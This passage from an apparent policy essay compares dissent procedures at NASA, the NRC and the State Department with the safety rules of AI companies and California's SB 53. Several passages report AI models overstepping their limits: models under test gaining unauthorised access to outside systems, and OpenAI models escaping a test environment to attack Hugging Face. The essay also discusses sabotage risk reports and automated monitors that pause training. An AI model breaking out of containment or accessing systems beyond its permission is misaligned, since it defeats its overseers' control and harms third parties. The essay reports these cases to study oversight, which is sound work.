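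The new deadlines came just as the NRC began to rewrite many of its rules. In March the agency approved a revised inspection programme that, according to NRC, changes how inspectors evaluate findings that are "more than minor". In a paper proposing changes to such screening, NRC staff had disclosed a non-concurrence on that point to the commissioners, as the rules require. In September Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund the agency, demanded every non-concurrence and Differing Professional Opinion about the wider overhaul, with management's answers, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Congress could ask for these objections because staff had filed them on forms that the agency must keep.

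### Two shuttles

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints, and they recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C). The forecast was below freezing. NASA's booster managers disputed the engineers' reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it. During the break a senior executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote.

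When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the officials who gave the final approval had never heard about the argument.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation to launch. After he and the engineer Roger Boisjoly told investigators what had happened, the company gave them lesser duties. McDonald regained his standing because members of Congress threatened Thiokol's contracts, after which the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

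In January 2003 foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests. Managers cancelled one and never acted on the others. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

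The board found that managers had wanted engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove it safe. The engineers could not prove it was unsafe without the photographs. They had to request these from the people who ran the schedule, because nobody else they could ask had the authority to order them.

### NASA's formal dissent rule

After the Columbia accident, NASA gave engineering, safety and medical specialists their own chains of command, called technical authorities, separate from the managers responsible for a project's budget and schedule. A project manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement needs the relevant authority's approval.

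Under NASA's rules, anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but fully support it, or raise a formal dissent. The second option is close to "disagree and commit". For a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint paper containing the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations. The paper goes to the next level of management for a decision, and the level above that must be told. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the agency's administrator. In an emergency, both sides can argue the case orally and write it up afterwards.

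The joint paper makes it hard for a manager to summarise the objection unfairly, as British ministers can do with objections from other departments. The rules set no fixed deadline. A project manager can go ahead while the dispute continues, but must tell the next level of management about the risk.

The procedure was tested publicly in June 2006, before the launch of the shuttle Discovery. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief safety officer, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, opposed the launch because foam might still break off parts of the fuel tank and hit the orbiter. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, so the main danger was to the vehicle. O'Connor and Scolese accepted his reasoning about the crew and did not try to block the launch, but they recorded their objections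 on the flight readiness certificate. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

The safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, since a risky launch will usually succeed. But he overruled his two most senior technical officials on the record and gave his reasons, and they stayed in their jobs. None of Thiokol's engineers had the chance to dissent this way in 1986.

People may be reluctant to speak even where formal dissent procedures exist. A consultancy's 2004 survey of NASA found that staff were not fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. In July 2025 almost 300 current and former NASA employees signed a public letter, the Voyager Declaration, many of them anonymously. They protested against budget and staff cuts and warned against weakening the technical authorities for any reason other than safety. NASA replied that it would never compromise on safety. Earlier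 that month the Environmental Protection Agency had suspended about 140 employees for signing their own protest letter, which may explain why so many at NASA withheld their names.

In February 2026 NASA published its investigation of the 2024 test flight of Starliner, a Boeing spacecraft whose thruster failures had led the agency to bring the crew home on another vehicle. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failures were in decision-making and leadership, not hardware. The argument over whether to return the crew on Starliner had become unprofessional. NASA's formal rule on dissent let people object but did not ensure that colleagues would treat them well.

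### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Secretary of State William Rogers created the Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War. The year before, about 50 of them had signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon had wanted to fire them. Any American employee of the State Department can use the channel to disagree on substantive questions of foreign policy, without a supervisor's approval. Complaints about management or personnel don't qualify.

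The State Department's Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary, has to acknowledge a dissent message within two working days. It sends copies to the secretary and other senior officials, and should normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The disputed policy stays in effect in the meantime. The rules forbid retaliation, but they also treat the messages as internal and bar dissenters from publishing them.

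The State Department's Dissent Channel has a poor record of changing policy. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a message from his staff condemning their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept supporting Pakistan, and the department recalled Blood. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged air strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. Some diplomats credit a message from the 1990s with helping to bring about the peace agreement in Bosnia, but there were many other pressures for an agreement.

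The best-known message followed President Trump's January 2017 order suspending entry to the United States for people from seven mostly Muslim countries. About a thousand employees signed it, arguing that the ban would not make Americans safer and would offend allies whose help the country needed. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said the signatories should "either get with the program or they can go". Courts blocked the order within days, independently of the message, and the administration replaced it. The Supreme Court upheld a third version in 2018.

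The historian Hannah Gurman argued in *The Other Plumbers Unit* (2011) that the department's leaders designed the channel largely to contain dissent and keep it out of the press. This resembles Hirschman's account of officials who dissented over Vietnam. A more favourable view is that the channel gives leaders information they might not otherwise get, which can be useful even when they reject the advice. The messages stay secret, so outsiders can seldom tell whether one influenced a later decision.

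In February 2025 Trump signed an order making failure to implement his foreign policy "faithfully" grounds for dismissal. The order left the Dissent Channel in place, and a diplomat who objects and then carries out the policy should be safe under both the order and the channel's rules. But an employee who fears dismissal may still choose not to object. The following month Reuters reported that more than 700 people had signed a dissent message against the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's foreign aid agency. The State Department absorbed what was left of USAID in July.

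### Ruling on an objection or replying to it

| Procedure | Who can object | Who answers, and by when | Does work stop? | Who can find the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | People working on a draft | An executive above the signer; 11 to 15 business days | Normally, until the evaluation is finished | NRC staff; the public if managers release it |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | Almost any employee or contractor | The head of the responsible office; 11 to 21 business days | No | NRC staff; the public if managers release it |
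| NASA formal dissent | Anyone who disputes a decision | The next level of management, up to the administrator; no fixed deadline | Not always | People with access to project records |
| State Department Dissent Channel | American employees | The Policy Planning Staff; normally 30 to 60 working days | No | Senior officials; the public only rarely |

All four procedures put the objection in writing and send it to someone besides the objector's own boss. They differ more in how they answer the objection and whether people can find it later. Of the three agencies, the NRC makes old objections easiest to find, because its staff can look up closed cases years afterwards. NASA does better on who reviews the objection, because a dispute starts with a manager above the one who made the decision. An NRC objector may have to appeal before anyone outside the responsible office can overturn the decision.

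Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report dissent to leaders from those that try to resolve it, and notes that agencies tend to use the second kind for technical disputes. The reason is partly practical, since an inspector has to know whether a pump meets the requirement, and a launch team has to know whether the seals will work in the cold. If nobody rules on the objection, the work goes ahead on the assumption that the objector is wrong, as it did with Challenger. A ruling also commits a named person to a claim that evidence can later support or refute.

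Policy disputes often lack an answer of that kind. No panel of experts could establish whether the United States should accept fewer refugees, and a panel with the power to decide would take the question away from the president voters elected to settle it. The dissenter can reasonably expect proof that the responsible official has read her argument and a reply that addresses it, but not a second vote on the policy.

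Many objections combine claims about policy with claims about fact. On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul used the Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops withdrew, and to urge a faster evacuation. Whether to leave Afghanistan was a policy question, but the warning of collapse was a forecast that other officials could have tested against the intelligence. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, read the message, and the department replied within days. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

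Congress later demanded the message. The department resisted for months, arguing that disclosure would discourage diplomats from writing candidly, and in 2023 it let some members read a version without the signatories' names. The Federal Reserve's transcripts lend some support to this argument, but it is a stronger reason to withhold the signatories' names than to withhold their forecast. NASA's rule would have required the embassy staff and the officials who disagreed with them to write down which facts they agreed on, and someone senior to both to decide how many weeks to plan for.

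## What AI companies' written rules say about safety objections

AI companies mostly write their own rules for handling staff safety objections and can change them at short notice, whereas Congress can set such rules for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The companies' rules belong to their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which AI capabilities require which precautions, and who decides. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared three frameworks in an early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies only intended to explore oversight by boards or outside bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since settled who decides, but they have written less about what happens when someone inside the company thinks the decision is wrong.

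### From draft to board at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and giving its reasons for continuing. Anthropic has to describe the threats it considered, the test results and its precautions, then explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

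Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report. The company then asks its staff for "comprehensive internal feedback", particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consults outsiders it trusts. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Once they approve the report, they must promptly send it and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board.

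A critic's comment reaches people other than those who overruled it, even if the chief executive disliked it. The British attorney general's doubts about the Iraq war had no such protection in March 2003.

Anthropic's directors and trustees normally read the feedback after the decision, and nobody has to answer it. A director who reads a criticism cannot tell from the policy whether the drafters fixed the problem, rejected the point or overlooked it. The company doesn't promise to publish the feedback or disclose how much of it was critical.

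The board and the trust have a stronger role when a decision to go ahead depends in major part on what the company calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. In that case, both bodies must explicitly approve the report. The extra step makes sense because every company in a race can cite the dangers posed by its competitors. The argument may also come up often, because since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

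Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026, and the changelog lists the use of internal feedback as one of three points the revision addressed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company may use the feedback to improve the report itself as well as pass it on. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications. On its public page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained two other clarifications and mentioned smaller style edits, but did not mention the point about feedback.

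Using criticism to improve a draft is sensible, and draft dissents in the US Supreme Court can serve the same purpose. But if the drafters soften a sentence and the critic still disagrees with the conclusion, the public reads a report that looks as if nobody had objected. The directors and trustees also receive the feedback, so they can compare it with the report.

Timing is another limitation, because the policy attaches the feedback stage to risk reports and Anthropic does not publish one with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. A researcher who objects two days before an ordinary launch can write to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant release decisions, but the policy does not require the officer to record the objection or reply to it.

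### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's rules are much more detailed for staff who think the company has broken the policy. Staff can report this by name or anonymously, and can choose among recipients including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it finds, document the report and the findings, and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators did not substantiate. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

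If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy itself has no matching provision for reports about the chief executive, who approves every risk report jointly with that officer.

Anthropic sets out the procedure in a separate document. It gave staff a new version in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The new version offers more places to send a report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because someone who is unsure whether a rule applies may not want to start an investigation to find out.

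AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, analysed the first version of the reporting policy that Anthropic published. It noted that outside research partners and evaluators also seemed able to use the channel, and that Anthropic took anonymous reports through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. AIWI stressed that this was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. The policy covered suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while Anthropic handled other misconduct, including violations of law, under unpublished policies.

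Anthropic also limits its use of non-disparagement clauses, contract terms that forbid someone to criticise a company. It will not impose them on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Any such clause it offers must not prevent the person from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. This matters most to people who are leaving, since a secret clause could silence them just as they become free of the company's other demands. The policy does not remove anyone's duty to keep confidential information secret. Because it covers only contracts, it also gives no assurance about how a manager will treat an employee who publicly criticises a launch.

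### Where a disagreement of judgement goes

Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer follow every step of the policy and conclude that a model is very unlikely to sabotage the company's research. The researcher who ran the tests thinks they were too easy to support that conclusion. Nobody has broken the policy, so she can't use the procedure for reporting breaches. If the company is preparing a risk report, she can send her criticism as internal feedback. Otherwise she can raise it with her manager or in the company's internal chat, where colleagues may read it but nobody has to reply.

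Such disagreements are important because frontier safety decisions depend heavily on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Companies can also judge similar situations differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* recounts Anthropic's subsequent argument, in mid-August 2026, that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. Days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some work. An employee at either company could have agreed with the other company without accusing any colleague of breaking a rule.

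The researcher might try to turn her disagreement into a report of a breach. Anthropic intends its risk reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", and she could argue that this one isn't. But she would then be accusing colleagues of misleading people when her real complaint is about their tests. That accusation is harder to make and easier to dismiss, because an investigator could find that her colleagues sincerely believed what they wrote without deciding whether the tests were good enough.

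Anthropic's policy includes a promise to protect people from retaliation in its rules on noncompliance reports, but not in the stage where staff criticise a draft. An employee who thinks the evidence is weak therefore has less written protection if she says so honestly than if she alleges a breach. Anthropic may well treat these critics properly, and a company that asks for criticism has some interest in doing so.

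This arrangement has a reasonable defence. An investigator can usually establish whether a company skipped a required step, but competent researchers may never agree on whether a test was hard enough. A company with many opinionated researchers also could not formally investigate every disagreement. However, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff rarely use the agency's procedures for disagreements of judgement, so a company with similar procedures would probably receive too few such objections rather than too many.

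### Who reads the full report

Until July 2026 Anthropic promised to share the unredacted risk report with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. It now promises to share the full report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with everyone else who has that clearance. According to the changelog, some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate so widely, especially as the company grows. That concern is fair, because the framework is partly meant to stop attackers from stealing models that could help them make weapons, and a detailed account of a company's weak points would help those attackers.

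The change also weakens a check on redactions. Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a report covers what the company calls a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that an outside expert would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are serious enough to require a review. The policy adds that many employees will have read the unredacted report and can raise concerns if they think the redactions hide too much, but fewer people can now compare the two versions.

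The policy does not specify who chooses the 200 or whether they must include the people who criticised the draft. A researcher who criticised a sensitive passage could therefore be barred from reading its final version. The July revision does help outsiders by requiring Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report, at least in general terms.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply than Anthropic does. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership then makes the final decision. Leadership may reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee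 oversees these decisions and can ask for information, and the board can reverse them.

The framework has two levels of danger. A model that reaches the High level in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. Employees can raise concerns about suspected violations of the framework or about how the company implements it, a broader scope than Anthropic's procedure for breaches. OpenAI also promises to document the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary of its recommendation.

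The advisory group's members don't make the final decision, but their recommendation is recorded and the board committee can see it. A more junior researcher has to get her concern to the group first. The framework also doesn't require leaders to tell the public when they reject the group's advice, whereas British ministers normally tell the public when they overrule an accounting officer.

Outsiders usually see only the company's conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explained that the company had placed a new model, Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity and believed that its safeguards made the risk low enough for release. The document gives results from several tests and describes the remaining risks, but it does not mention the company's advisory group. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the group agreed unanimously or was split and overruled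 by the company's leaders.

A framework also does little for a warning that never enters its procedure. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives to say the company's security was inadequate, months before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked other organisations. How many people are left to do the assessing is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and the company's reply that the team remains.

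### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). During a test the month before, the company's models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra was approaching a level of danger that was hypothetical when the framework was first written. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to combine the company's new safeguards for training and release in a revised framework, but the old one still governed the decision on Astra two weeks later.

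By 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the new practices, but it published guidelines for one kind of decision in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to do, and builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written them. OpenAI now thinks structured safety documentation should come before any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

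Of the company rules discussed here, OpenAI's training safety guidelines come closest to requiring a dissenting opinion. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, summarises them. After the training team writes its safety case, someone else writes an objection report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

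This procedure improves on the Preparedness Framework because somebody has to answer the objection, and one unconvinced reviewer with enough seniority can stop the work without winning a vote. But only leaders have a veto, so a junior researcher still has to persuade one of them, and colleagues may be less frank with someone who has that power.

The objection report is also written by someone assigned to the task, who may stimulate less thought than a sincere critic, as devil's advocates did in Nemeth's research. The guidelines reduce this problem by asking the author to look for flaws in a particular document and estimate the risk independently, which may turn up new evidence. They would reduce it further if they let a researcher who already had doubts ask to write the report.

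OpenAI treats a warning from a machine quite differently from a warning from a person. According to the August announcement, software that monitors its models in training alerts the safety, security and research teams at once when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

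For an alarm of this kind, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, which is the rule that the Columbia investigators thought NASA had abandoned. A person who raises a doubt, by contrast, normally has to win an argument before anything stops. Part of the difference is justified, because engineers can check in half an hour whether a program reached the internet, but not whether a model is trustworthy. The September guidelines reduce the difference by requiring that the discovery of a problem that might invalidate a safety case trigger a plan for pausing every affected run.

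Bu reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally and expected to revise them within weeks. On 18 November the company published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its headings cover containment, testing, monitoring and incident disclosure, but not how staff settle disagreements. Staff may have reason to doubt how far written rules protect them. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in a letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their colleagues no longer knew what was allowed.

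### Google DeepMind and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the plan. The framework's examples of these bodies are a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence, a council on responsibility and safety, and Google's trust and compliance council. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes this part of the framework.

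Having several senior people approve a plan is a check on a project team. But the passage leaves open which council decides in a given case, and it has no procedure for disagreements within a council or between councils. An outsider would learn only that the councils had approved the plan, much as the public learns that the British cabinet has agreed a policy.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has thinner rules. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, it provides for risk owners, who are responsible for reducing particular dangers, and notes that employees have whistleblower protections if they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It does not create an internal procedure for hearing an objection. On paper, an xAI employee has more support for calling a regulator than for asking a manager to explain a decision. A call to a regulator only makes sense for the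 gravest concerns, so most objections would have nowhere to go.

### Disagreement that companies have published

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or otherwise act against human wishes. The company judged the risk of a catastrophe from such actions to be very low but not completely negligible. It published two reviews alongside the report, one by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, and one by METR. Both reviewers accepted the overall risk assessment but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

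The reviewers agreed with the conclusion for somewhat different reasons, as judges do in concurring opinions. Their reviews were still valuable because they showed readers which parts of the argument persuaded specialists and which did not, and because an internal team put its name to criticism of a document its employer was defending. Anthropic carried on with its work. The pilot did not test what the company would do with an internal review that rejected the conclusion, when publication would be most important and most difficult for the company.

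In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, which it sends them within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust. The chief executive has normally approved the report before those bodies receive it, so even reviewers who meet the deadline comment after the company has made its decision. Anthropic wants reviewers to finish before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later.

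The rules for outside reviewers are otherwise strong. Reviewers must be knowledgeable about dangerous capabilities and how tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic has to let reviewers publish whether they disagree with the report's main claims, and why. It cannot restrict what they write, including criticism of its conduct, except to protect confidential information. Since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer and has been able to request reviews that the policy does not otherwise require. However, different reviewers may examine different sections, so there may be no single outsider who reads the whole report.

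Under these rules, an outside expert has the right to publish disagreement, but the employee who ran the tests does not. This makes some sense, because a reviewer with no stake in the company is more credible to the public and has no career there to lose. But the reviewer works from what the company wrote, while an employee may know about a test that nobody ran or a result that looked odd and was left out of the second draft. The October 2025 pilot made both kinds of knowledge public, though the policy requires only the outside reviewer's contribution, and only for certain reports.

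### The legal minimum

California has the most specific law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest models. It protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them.

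This protection covers judgements about danger as well as reports of broken rules, so it is broader in one respect than Anthropic's procedure for breaches, but it is narrower in others. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The GPT-4o testers' unease would not have come close to that standard. The act also does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

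SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made a disclosure monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and must share disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Of the AI rules described here, only this one entitles an ordinary employee to regular updates on her warning, though the updates need not include a reasoned reply.

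The act makes large developers publish a safety framework and fines them for failing to follow it. Companies have responded by separating the document that the law can enforce from the one that contains their larger promises. Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. OpenAI's announcement (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation and as including practices beyond what the law requires. An employee who reports a breach of these voluntary promises may therefore not be reporting a breach of the law, and would then have to show that the danger itself was serious enough.

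Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act infringements. The directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects people who report breaches of the law, but not people who think a lawful decision was unwise. A researcher who has only ever worked in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on it.

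The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, addresses disagreement more directly. Its safety chapter commits companies to promoting a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include leaders who let staff challenge decisions about serious risks, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Companies should also not retaliate against workers who take well-founded information about such risks to the authorities. The code does not require companies to record or reply to individual challenges.

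When Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, the United States had no general federal statute written for AI employees. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, including those who report it inside the company. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill would protect more people than SB 53 and cover less severe dangers, but it would not require anyone to respond to their reports.

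Of the four tests of a visible objection, the companies' rules do worst on whether the objection gets an answer. The strongest rules apply only on certain occasions, such as a training run or a risk report.

| Rule | Does someone record it? | Who else sees it? | Must anyone answer it? | Who can find it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: staff feedback on a risk report | Yes, while the report is in draft | The board and the trust, after the decision | No | Directors and trustees; no promise to publish |
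| Anthropic: report of a breach | Yes | An officer or executive; the board in quarterly updates | The company must investigate and document its findings | The company; the public only if Anthropic gives notice |
| Anthropic: outside review of a risk report | Yes, but only outsiders write it | The public | No | Anyone, if the review is public |
| OpenAI: advisory group's recommendation | Yes | Leadership and the board's safety committee | Leaders decide; no duty to publish reasons | Employees can request a summary |
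| OpenAI: September 2026 guidelines on training | Yes, by an assigned author | Senior leaders with vetoes; the board's safety committee | Yes, the training team | The safety committee and auditors can see the safety case |
| Google DeepMind: approval by councils | Not specified | One or more councils see the plan | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI: August 2025 framework | No internal procedure | Government agencies, if the employee contacts them | No | Not specified |
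| California: SB 53 internal channel | Yes | Officers and directors, at least quarterly | Monthly updates on the investigation | The company; no duty to publish |

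## Safety disputes that surfaced at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Few of these rules are old enough to have a track record. The nearest substitute is the disputes that have become public since 2023, most of them at OpenAI. The people involved objected to very different things, including weak safety research, advertising and military contracts.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified in a lawsuit that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the complaints disappear, so Altman had no chance to answer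 them.

Three senior researchers resigned within a day of Altman's removal, according to *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023). They included Jakub Pachocki, the research director, and Aleksander Madry, who led the company's evaluation of AI risks. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

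It is unclear how much the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review for the new board concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. Both accounts could be right, because a board that distrusts its chief executive will also doubt what he tells it about safety, although the charge itself was about personal conduct.

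Hirschman thought that a credible threat to leave makes managers listen. At OpenAI, the staff used that threat to reverse a decision by the directors, the only people there who could overrule the chief executive. Any employee who later considered taking a complaint to the board knew what had happened to the last directors who acted on one.

### The safety researchers who left in 2024

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company created in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He had gone through ordinary internal channels, arguing with his superiors and asking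 for resources. Lawfare quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get the computing power it needed.

Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Later that month it created a Safety and Security Committee of the board that included Altman. He left the committee in September so that it could oversee the company independently.

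Lawfare attributes the team's fate to OpenAI no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence doesn't establish this, since executives can take a risk seriously and still think a fifth of the company's computing power is too much to devote to it. But OpenAI made its promise publicly and never published how much computing power the team received, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the promise.

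At least seven people who worked on the safety of very advanced AI left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024, according to a Vox count reported by The Decoder. The count includes two people the company dismissed, one who worked on policy and law, and William Saunders, who resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. By August, Fortune had added eight more names, including co-founder John Schulman, who said on leaving that OpenAI's leaders supported safety research and that he wanted to concentrate on it at Anthropic. The list of departures therefore includes both people who left after disagreements and people who preferred a job elsewhere.

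Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for more powerful AI, resigned in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely than he could as an employee, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready. OpenAI dissolved his team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon afterwards, partly because of his departure and the team's dissolution, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

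Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported Brundage's exit together with a complaint by Suchir Balaji, another former researcher, that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. The two stories appeared in the same week. A court can rule on Balaji's complaint, but no outside body had the job of reviewing Brundage's judgement about preparedness.

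In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised a third safety group, its preparedness team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, though it disputes that it shut the team down. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would bring "deeper integration" between safety and model development, Calcalist reported. Safety staff who sit with the developers may well hear about problems sooner. But they also lose a manager whose main job is to take their side, and Asch's subjects found it much harder to resist a majority without an ally.

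### Dismissals, exit agreements and the right to warn

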